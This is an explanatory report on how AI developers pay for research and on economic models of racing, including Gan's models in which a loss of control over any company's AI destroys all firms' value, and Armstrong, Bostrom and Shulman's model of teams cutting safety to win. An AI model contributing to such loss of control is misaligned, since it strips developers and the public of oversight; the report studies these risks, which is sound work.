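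Once a company has signed contracts like these, its research depends less on how many customers it has in any given month. If sales disappoint, it will have spare chips that researchers could use, for as long as it can pay for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the risk in a podcast early in 2026, saying that if growth were fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". A company facing that risk would have a strong reason to sell harder and release products sooner, so spending on research can increase commercial pressure as well as result from it.

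### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, and it is much harder to tell who pays for its research. A Reuters source, cited by The Paypers, said OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year, so OpenAI had not earned $50 billion in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualised the same way, comes to about $68 billion.

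OpenAI's older plans suggest it expected to rely on investors for longer. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI needed revenue of at least $100 billion in 2028 and planned to make an operating loss of $47 billion that year. At that revenue, its costs would be about $147 billion, and sales would cover about 68% of them. Both companies have grown so much since then that these figures are better evidence of what OpenAI expected at the time than of what will happen.

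Google and Meta don't need customers for their AI models to pay for research, because they can use revenue from businesses they built years before ChatGPT existed. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, nearly all from advertising on its social networks, and it spent about $72 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of just over $400 billion that year, most of it from advertising, and spent about $91 billion on capital projects. Neither company's capital spending was all for AI.

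This makes the link between AI products and AI research looser at these companies. A new assistant from Meta can lose money for years without threatening the company's research budget, as long as people keep using Instagram. Meta spends on it because it hopes for sales and fears losing users to a rival's assistant. But in October 2026 even Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in outside funding, so its research plans had grown beyond what advertising alone could comfortably support.

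Google also uses its advertising money to fund a competitor, Anthropic. It has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. People who shop on Amazon or click on ads in Google Search have therefore helped pay for Claude, even if they have never used it.

### How much comes from games, answers and assistants?

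Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. NDTV Profit reports that about 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, mainly to companies. The remaining 20%, or about $3.3 billion, is a rough upper limit on consumer subscription revenue, because it also includes subscriptions that companies buy for their staff. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also put businesses' share at roughly 80% before Anthropic's prospectus came out.

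Customers spend much of this money on coding. Hindustan Times attributes most of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, and The Paypers singles out its programming tool, Claude Code. The accounts don't separate coding from other uses, so its exact share is unknown. Anthropic's research budget depends more on a few hundred companies than on the millions of people who chat with Claude. Two customers supplied about a fifth of its revenue, and about 250 each spent at least $10 million over a year. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express.

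Demand from programmers also helps research in a way that demand for games or travel bookings doesn't, because the tool that companies pay for is one that Anthropic's staff use to build the next model. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That figure comes from Anthropic itself, and an AI can write most of the code without doing most of the difficult thinking.

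OpenAI has relied much more on individuals. In October 2024, Friar, its chief financial officer, told Bloomberg that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of its revenue. That share has probably fallen as OpenAI has sold more to businesses. Advertising is too recent to have paid for much of the company's research so far.

As a rough estimate, if consumers still supplied 75% of OpenAI's annualised $50 billion, they would be paying it $37.5 billion a year. A fifth of Anthropic's $68 billion would add about $13.6 billion, bringing the total to about $51 billion, or 43% of the two companies' combined revenue. People almost certainly pay less than this for answers and personal assistance, because the OpenAI share is an old figure, the Anthropic share is an upper limit, and many people use personal subscriptions to write code or do their jobs.

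Question answering provides most of the money that these three uses contribute to AI research, though the total is uncertain. It was the first use that large numbers of people paid a language model for, and ChatGPT's success persuaded investors to fund the rest of the research. It also supports AI research at Google through advertisements beside search results, although that business is much older than the models it now pays for. The personal assistants of 2026 arrived too late to have financed much of the research behind them. So far they have contributed mainly by raising hopes of future sales, which have helped to raise share prices and probably encouraged companies to sign contracts for more chips. These developers earn almost nothing from games.

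### When customers take chips from researchers

Customers also use chips that researchers want. Because Anthropic already has more demand than compute, a sudden rise in demand forces it to turn customers away, rent more chips at short notice, or take some from its researchers.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a simple way to calculate what the last choice costs. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a developer's compute into three shares that must add up to the whole:

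x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for inference for customers. Gan assumes starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, for a scenario in which AI systems have begun to automate the research.

The pace of capability research depends on how much compute it gets:

pace = φ(F) · (x · K)^ε

K is the company's total compute and F is the capability its models have reached. The function φ(F) rises with F because better models help with research, and ε measures how strongly research responds to compute. Gan sets ε at ½, so the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Doubling the research chips makes research about 41% faster, and halving them makes it about 29% slower.

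In the scenario, total compute doubles every six months, and a developer with the starting shares reaches the most advanced models after 18 months. If it gives half of its research chips to customers throughout, it takes 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower developer does more of its work later, when it has more chips. Without the growth in compute, the delay would be about 7.5 months.

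Customers in Gan's model don't pay for the service, and the supply of chips grows at the same rate however many customers there are. Adding their payments changes the result. Suppose a developer rents 100 units of compute at $1 million each per year and divides them as Gan does. When demand jumps, it moves 15 units from research to customers for a year. Each of those units leaves $4 million after paying for the compute, partners' fees and marketing. The extra $60 million rents another 60 units, which arrive after a year, and the developer goes back to dividing its compute in the original proportions.

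| | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Total compute | Research pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the jump | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 | 1.00 |
| First year after it | 35 | 5 | 60 | 100 | 0.84 |
| Second year | 80 | 8 | 72 | 160 | 1.26 |

The extra demand slows research in the first year to √(35 ÷ 50), or 84%, of its normal pace, and the company falls about two months behind where it would have been. In the second year, the extra demand raises the pace to √(80 ÷ 50), or 126% of normal. The company catches up a little over seven months into that year and is more than a month ahead by the end of it.

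The result depends on how much money the company keeps from each customer. In the example, it needs about $2.4 million per unit to catch up within two years. The $4 million is close to Anthropic's recent experience. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about $4.50, after those costs, for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. A year earlier, it kept only about 2 cents. At that time, a jump in demand would have taken chips from researchers and paid for almost nothing in return, unless it also led investors to put in more money.

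A company can avoid the slow first year if it finds spare chips to rent immediately. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts. It says these contracts cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead and were the main reason for that quarter's operating loss. In this case, extra demand reduced the company's profits more than its research. Anthropic is now building up dedicated infrastructure to replace the contracts.

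Anthropic's accounts show no sign that customers have crowded out research over longer periods. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold, but its spending on compute for paying customers rose only 2.3-fold. Spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Paying customers' share of total compute spending fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. This was possible partly because more efficient models needed less computing for each answer. Anthropic also protected its researchers' compute by leaving some customers unserved. Researchers may still have lost chips for a few weeks at a time, which half-yearly accounts would not show.

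Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. A fivefold rise in spending would then make research only about 2.2 times as fast, if each dollar bought the same amount of compute and all of the increase went to capability research. If research responds less strongly to compute than that, customers' money would speed it up even less.

Gan built the model to answer a different question, whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but delays both better models and the chips that customers could use once the most intensive research is over. The answer therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can use. With the starting shares, Gan finds that customers should give up the compute if their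 share would later rise above 63.5%, and that capability research should also contribute if the customers' share would stay below that.

The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of a company's compute. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes from those accounts that capability research is the cheaper source. But that 73% includes spending on people who use Claude for free. Tom's Hardware estimates that the share without them is at least 66%, which still includes safety research and Anthropic's own office use of Claude. The share for capability research alone could easily be below 64%.

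## How much faster does rivalry make development?

A developer can spend its customers' money on faster research or keep it as profit. A rival gives the developer a reason to spend it on research, perhaps more than the research is worth to the industry as a whole. Economists have studied races like this since the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind.

### Why a race can raise spending

Suppose a patent on a new drug is worth $100 million. A research team costs $30 million and has a 50% chance of finding the drug. A company with no rivals would hire one team and expect a profit of $20 million. A second team would raise the chance of success to 75%, adding $25 million in expected value, but it would cost $30 million, so the company wouldn't hire it.

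Now suppose two companies can each hire a team, and if both teams succeed, each company is equally likely to get the patent. Each has a 37.5% chance of winning, worth $37.5 million, so both hire a team. Together they spend $60 million and expect a joint profit of $15 million, whereas a single company would spend $30 million and expect a profit of $20 million. The second company gains partly by taking $12.5 million of expected income from the first, which economists call business stealing. A third company could expect an income of only about $29 million, so it would stay out.

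The race makes the invention more likely. Racing is wasteful for the companies, but it may still benefit patients if the drug is worth more to them than they pay for it.

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) applies this reasoning to the date of an invention. In Loury's model, a company pays for its research at the start, and the more it pays, the sooner it can expect a breakthrough. Adding companies brings the expected date forward, even though each one spends less because it is less likely to win. Each also spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores that its rivals are doing the same work. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde assumed instead that companies pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Under that assumption, each company spends more when it has more rivals. AI developers do some of both, since they sign contracts for chips years ahead but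 can change how their researchers use them from week to week.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that in races with many steps, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them closes. If AI companies behave this way, rivalry should speed up development most when their best models are about equally good.

### The inverted U

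More competition can also discourage innovation, because it reduces what a company earns from catching up. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared companies that are level with companies that have fallen behind. The following profits are invented, but they illustrate the argument:

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit when level with a rival | 40 | 5 |
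| Profit after getting one step ahead | 60 | 50 |
| **Gain from getting ahead** | **20** | **45** |
| Profit when one step behind | 10 | 0 |
| Profit after catching up | 40 | 5 |
| **Gain from catching up** | **30** | **5** |

Fierce competition gives equally advanced companies a strong reason to innovate, since they earn almost nothing unless they get ahead. But under the same competition, a company that has fallen behind has little to gain from catching up. As competition increases from a low level, the effect on equally advanced companies is stronger at first, so innovation rises. As competition increases further, more industries end up with one leader and a follower that has stopped trying to catch up, so innovation falls. A graph of innovation against competition therefore looks like an upside-down U.

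Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on British companies from 1973 to 1994, using profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation. The result may not hold everywhere. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with US data in 2013, he found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased.

The leading AI developers are nearly level, so according to the theory, they have strong reasons to innovate. Price cuts may make catching up less worthwhile for companies further behind.

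### Gan's race between three companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan also tried to estimate the effect of rivalry on AI development. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts a fixed 5% of its compute into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, companies race by cutting safety. As in Gan's model of how one developer divides its compute, total compute doubles every six months.

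Each company has a business worth B, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe. One company also wins a prize, commercial leadership, worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning but does not guarantee it:

p₁ = e^(−κT₁) ÷ (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

Here p₁ is the first company's chance of winning, the T's are the companies' arrival dates in months, and κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which gives a company that arrives a year before two rivals a 55% chance of winning if those rivals arrive at the same time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

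Speed also creates a shared danger. A loss of control over any company's AI would destroy the value of all three businesses. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, although it also means spending longer at each level. Each company tries to maximise:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

H is the total danger over the period, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Π is the prize, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, which makes later income worth less.

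A company that slows down on its own reduces only the danger from its own models, a third of the total, but it gives up ground to both rivals. A rule that slows all three reduces the whole danger, and nobody loses ground. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce H before it is worth accepting:

- Under a common rule: r = 0.25%
- For one of N racing companies: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%

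π, the prize's share of everything at stake, is half here. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, cutting H by 0.083 lowers that chance by about two percentage points. A racing company would reject a month's delay that lowered it by less than this, but under a rule common to all companies, a month's delay would be worth accepting even if it achieved a small fraction of that reduction.

| Case in Gan's model | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
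| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Racing therefore makes development nearly four times as fast as under a common rule. A single company with no rivals would choose the same pace as the common rule, since both calculations give 0.25% when N = 1.

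Adding companies speeds up the race because each has more rivals to take the prize from. But Gan assumes that every new company has its own compute and that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, adding a fourth or fifth company may lead all of them to do less research, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

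Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, because each could gain by breaking it. The rule would have to bind every company and limit research itself, which the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not do.

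Fully open publication slows the companies to the same pace as a common rule. If every company publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each company's research brings the arrival date and the danger closer for all of them equally. The usual argument for patents is that companies have less reason to pay for research that rivals can copy right away. In Gan's model, that weaker incentive is an advantage because moving fast is so dangerous.

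In practice, publication is slower and less complete. Epoch AI measured a four-month lead for closed models over downloadable ones. With Gan's κ, that lead would multiply a company's odds against a rival by about 1.35, so much of the reason to race would remain. Even a downloadable model does not reveal everything its developer learned while making it.

### What the 69 months depend on

The 18 months are an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which companies put half their compute into capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that would make three companies behave that way. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and how much slower the companies would go if they acted together, but not that real companies race at this speed.

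The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from the same scenario. With a 25% chance instead, a common rule still cuts research to below 1% of compute, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference in risk between racing and coordination. Below about 12%, the method stops working because no value of κ produces the assumed race. Impatience and the shared danger alone would then make companies go even faster. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys were not about a full-speed race, so the right figure for this scenario could be higher.

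The method also cannot reproduce the assumed 50% share if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that getting through the period faster has its own safety benefit. The contest may still matter in this case. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the period to a year, companies put 95% of their compute into research.

The 69-month figure depends partly on two further assumptions. First, delay is useful in the model only because safety researchers learn something in that time. If they learned nothing, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Second, compute keeps growing regardless of the race. After 69 months it has doubled more than 11 times, so 0.06% of the final stock is more than all the compute a company had at the start. In reality, companies that had almost stopped their research might buy far fewer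 chips.

The common rule sets a slow pace because companies fear a catastrophe. With no danger, racing and cooperating companies in this model would both go as fast as they could, so rivalry would add no speed. Gan leaves customers' payments out of the companies' decisions, so the model is little help in estimating how much rivalry speeds up ordinary product development.

### How often the lead changed hands

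The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They led for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI, and none led for as long as 100 days.

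The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counted models, not companies, and OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025 with four models in a row: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Some of the margins were also tiny. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a gap well within the uncertainty of both scores.

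The race between companies was still close. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by Artificial Analysis.

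Frequent changes in the lead show that the companies are close together, but they can happen even when progress is slow. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score rose by about 35 points in 17 steps, or roughly two points per step. Competition may have led companies to release the same progress in smaller pieces.

Such short leads may also make the prize smaller. The economist Brad DeLong argues that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market if the best model's advantage has shrunk as much as reported (DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*). At Gan's value of κ, a seven-week lead over two tied rivals would raise a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 36%. If each month of lead mattered half as much as Gan assumes, the three companies would take about 29 months instead of 18.

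### Releases that companies brought forward

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. A week later, as technology shares fell, Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January and a research agent two days later.

This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affected a schedule, but the effect may have been small. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman said that o3-mini was finished and would be released in about two weeks, which is almost exactly when it arrived. OpenAI may have brought the agent forward instead, but it has not published its original plans.

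In February 2025, Reuters reported that DeepSeek also wanted to release its next model, R2, before the planned date in May. It released an update to R1 at the end of May instead, and its next major version, V4, came out in April 2026. The Financial Times reported that problems with training on Huawei's chips had caused a delay, so wanting to move faster did not help much when the company lacked suitable hardware.

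Companies also seem to have hurried out ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-5.2 because of rivals. In each case the model, or something close to it, already existed, so rivalry mostly moved up the release date, probably by weeks or months. Earlier releases can still speed up research a little, since they bring in revenue sooner and show rivals what is possible.

### Why has the index risen so steadily?

If rivalry and customers' money were making research much faster, one might expect the best score on the index to rise more steeply each year. Epoch AI found one such change, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at about 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose at about 16 points a year. Over roughly the same period,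 Anthropic's half-yearly revenue grew 14-fold.

The straight line is not built into the index. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, the method puts tests of different difficulty on one scale without using dates or compute, and can detect a rapid acceleration. But a one-point gain need not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If going from 150 to 165 takes more research than going from 135 to 150, a steady rise in the score means researchers are achieving more each year.

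The timing of the change in 2024 is weak evidence that rivalry speeds up progress. The change came less than six weeks after GPT-4 lost its lead. But GPT-4 had led for so long because nobody, including OpenAI, had released anything better, so its long lead and the flat stretch in the top score are largely the same fact. The date of the change is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

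New technology explains the speedup at least as well as rivalry does. Epoch AI links the faster rise to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only about 6 points a year. Rivalry may have helped the technique spread, since DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI released its first ones.

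The steady rise since then could mean that extra money makes little difference, because progress depends on ideas and on experiments that take time. It could also mean that companies must keep spending more to maintain the same pace, as happened with computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

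If AI is similar, rivalry may matter a great deal even though the line is straight. Suppose the index rises by the same number of points each time a company triples its compute, and a company that triples it every year gains 15 points a year. Without rivals, the company might only double its compute each year and gain about 9.5 points. Both lines would be straight, so someone who saw only one of them could not tell how much rivalry had added.

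It may also be too early to see the effect of the latest revenue. Because Anthropic buys computing capacity a year or more ahead, much of the money it earned in 2026 will pay for research in 2027 or later. Some of that revenue may have replaced investors' money, so total funding may have grown by less than revenue did.

The idea that companies must spend more to keep the same pace seems the most plausible, because compute for research has grown so quickly without a matching change in the rate of progress. But this doesn't show how much of that spending was due to rivals.

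### Other causes of speed

Rivalry between states could speed up AI even if no company feared another, but so far the sides have mostly been unequal. Epoch AI reports that American companies have developed every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The Chinese company DeepSeek still affected OpenAI's plans with R1, although R1 scored lower than o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. R1 was cheap and free to copy, so it threatened OpenAI's prices more than its technical lead.

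Governments can also slow a rival down. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that American companies have about ten times as much compute as a result, and that this gives them their seven-month lead. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000 (Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). State rivalry may therefore speed up American companies while holding back the Chinese companies that might have put more pressure on them.

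**Belief in general AI as a goal** came before customers. DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, when they had nothing to sell. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the same aim. Some of the people involved would probably have pursued it without any competitor, as long as someone paid for the chips. But belief is hard to separate from rivalry. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

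**Cheaper compute** helps all developers, whether or not they are racing. The amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by roughly 30% to 40% a year. But until 2024, the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year, so most of the increase came from companies spending more. Better methods have probably mattered more than cheaper chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the compute needed to match the language ability of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Rivalry may have encouraged companies to fund the research that produced many of these methods, so this cause isn't fully independent of rivalry either.

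**AI used in AI research** could make progress accelerate, because a better model helps researchers find the methods to build an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips, each additional point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

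The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, shows signs of this. Epoch AI found that contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. If the loop becomes strong enough, AI development could accelerate even if competition stayed the same, and an observer might wrongly attribute the acceleration to competition.

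### What evidence could separate the causes?

Companies' internal schedules would be the most useful records. If they showed that a developer moved a release date earlier just after a rival's launch, that would be good evidence that rivalry affected the date. Researchers would need many schedules, including ones that didn't change after a rival's launch, because companies mainly announce the changes that make them look fast.

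Outsiders can't tell from schedules whether research itself went faster. They would need to know how companies divided their compute from month to month. Harris and Vickers's theory predicts that companies put more into research as the gap between them closes. If customers' demand matters more, research should follow revenue and chip deliveries, whatever rivals have just released. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

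In November 2026, OpenAI released a history of its base models' perplexity and asked other developers to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, so a lower score is better. A score of 8 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. If companies dated each score by when the model finished training, outsiders could compare a company's internal progress with its releases. If scores improved steadily but releases bunched around rivals' launches, that would suggest rivalry mostly affects when companies release models. However, base models have not yet had the reasoning training that seems to explain much of the progress since 2024, so this measure would miss an important part of the race.

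Sudden changes that affect only one cause would help most. If a new export rule cut off chips to Chinese companies, researchers could check whether American companies slowed down as the threat receded. If a technical fault or a court order stopped one company's research for several months, they could see whether its rivals slowed down or sped up to take advantage. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses and speed up if it is small.

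## Why would a company under pressure spend less on safety?

Gan's model holds safety research at a fixed share of compute, but a real company can also move faster by testing less. Researchers have modelled that choice in several ways and reached different answers. Their models differ mainly in who suffers when something goes wrong and whether companies can respond to what their rivals do.

### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

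Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. (Their report became a journal article in 2016.) Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that it causes a disaster is 1 − s, which depends only on its own level of safety, s.

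How hard the teams race depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) count a disaster as worth 0 to everyone and a safe win as worth 1 to the winner. If s is the probability that the win is safe, the winner can expect s and each loser can expect (1 − e) × s.

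Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It would then win with a safety level just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

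This simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff if it loses | Runner-up's payoff if it overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
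| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the leader raised its safety to 0.8 when enmity was 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.5. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 if it won this way and 0.4 if it lost, so it would overtake the leader, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to about 50%. The leader in this model takes risks because the runner-up would otherwise take larger ones.

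Bova and colleagues use the same model to study the windfall clause, a proposal for reducing enmity. Companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, which makes losing the race less bad. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner must give away half the prize, and companies consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to about 0.63 by their formula. A company with a lead of 0.3 can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 52%. The promise could take effect only once every competitor had signed, to make joining safe for each company. Companies would still have to trust the winner to keep its promise, even though it might have become powerful enough to ignore the contract.

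### More teams and more information

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting precautions, which makes the race safer. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
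| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is one third of the capability range with two teams and one sixth with five. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

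Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Without that information, a team can't tell whether cutting its precautions would win the race, but it does know that cutting them would make a win more dangerous. If it can see a rival just ahead, it also knows how much safety it would have to give up to overtake.

This conclusion depends on each team choosing its level of safety once and being unable to change it after seeing what the others do, but AI developers make this choice repeatedly.

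### When regulation helps the racers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team loses everything in a disaster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts instead with a setback that hurts only the company that took the risk. Its race has many rounds. A safe company moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions, while an unsafe company moves faster but may lose everything it has earned. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

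Suppose an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast and has a 50% chance of a setback. The prize for finishing first is so large and so close that everything else hardly matters. If the prize is worth 1 for each round that a safe company needs to finish, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

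Two safe companies split the prize and earn 0.5 each per round. An unsafe company racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe company would need, which is worth 1.5 per round, but it has a 50% chance of a setback that wipes this out, so it earns 0.75 on average. A company earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. But two unsafe companies earn less than two safe ones, so both would gain from a regulator that required them to be safe.

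This changes with the size of the risk. If s is the speed of an unsafe company and p is its chance of a setback, two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones when:

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe behaviour spreads without regulation when:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between them, and above 78% companies become careful without it. Below 33%, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones because the benefit of finishing sooner outweighs the risk of a setback, so Han and colleagues conclude that compulsory safety would reduce welfare.

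With more companies in the race, regulation helps over a wider range of risks. But when the prize is a long way off, income from each round matters more, and companies mostly act safely already. In that case, Han and colleagues find that at some low levels of risk, a regulator should encourage companies to take more risks.

However, they measure welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race. They also test a version in which a setback hurts the other racers, and get broadly similar results when the prize is close, but neither version counts harm to customers or the public. A company might gladly accept a 30% chance of a setback to finish in two-thirds of the time, but a customer who loses money in that setback might not. The finding that regulation backfires is therefore weak evidence against rules that protect people outside the race.

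### What makes cooperation possible

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield ask what would lead companies to be careful together. They identify five conditions that make this more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to be careful.
- All of them gain more when everyone is careful.
- A company loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one.
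- A company gains less by taking advantage of careful rivals.
- All of them lose more when nobody is careful.

Suppose two companies each earn 4 if both are careful and 1 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 3. A company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a customer or government made up part of the careful company's loss, so that it earned 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

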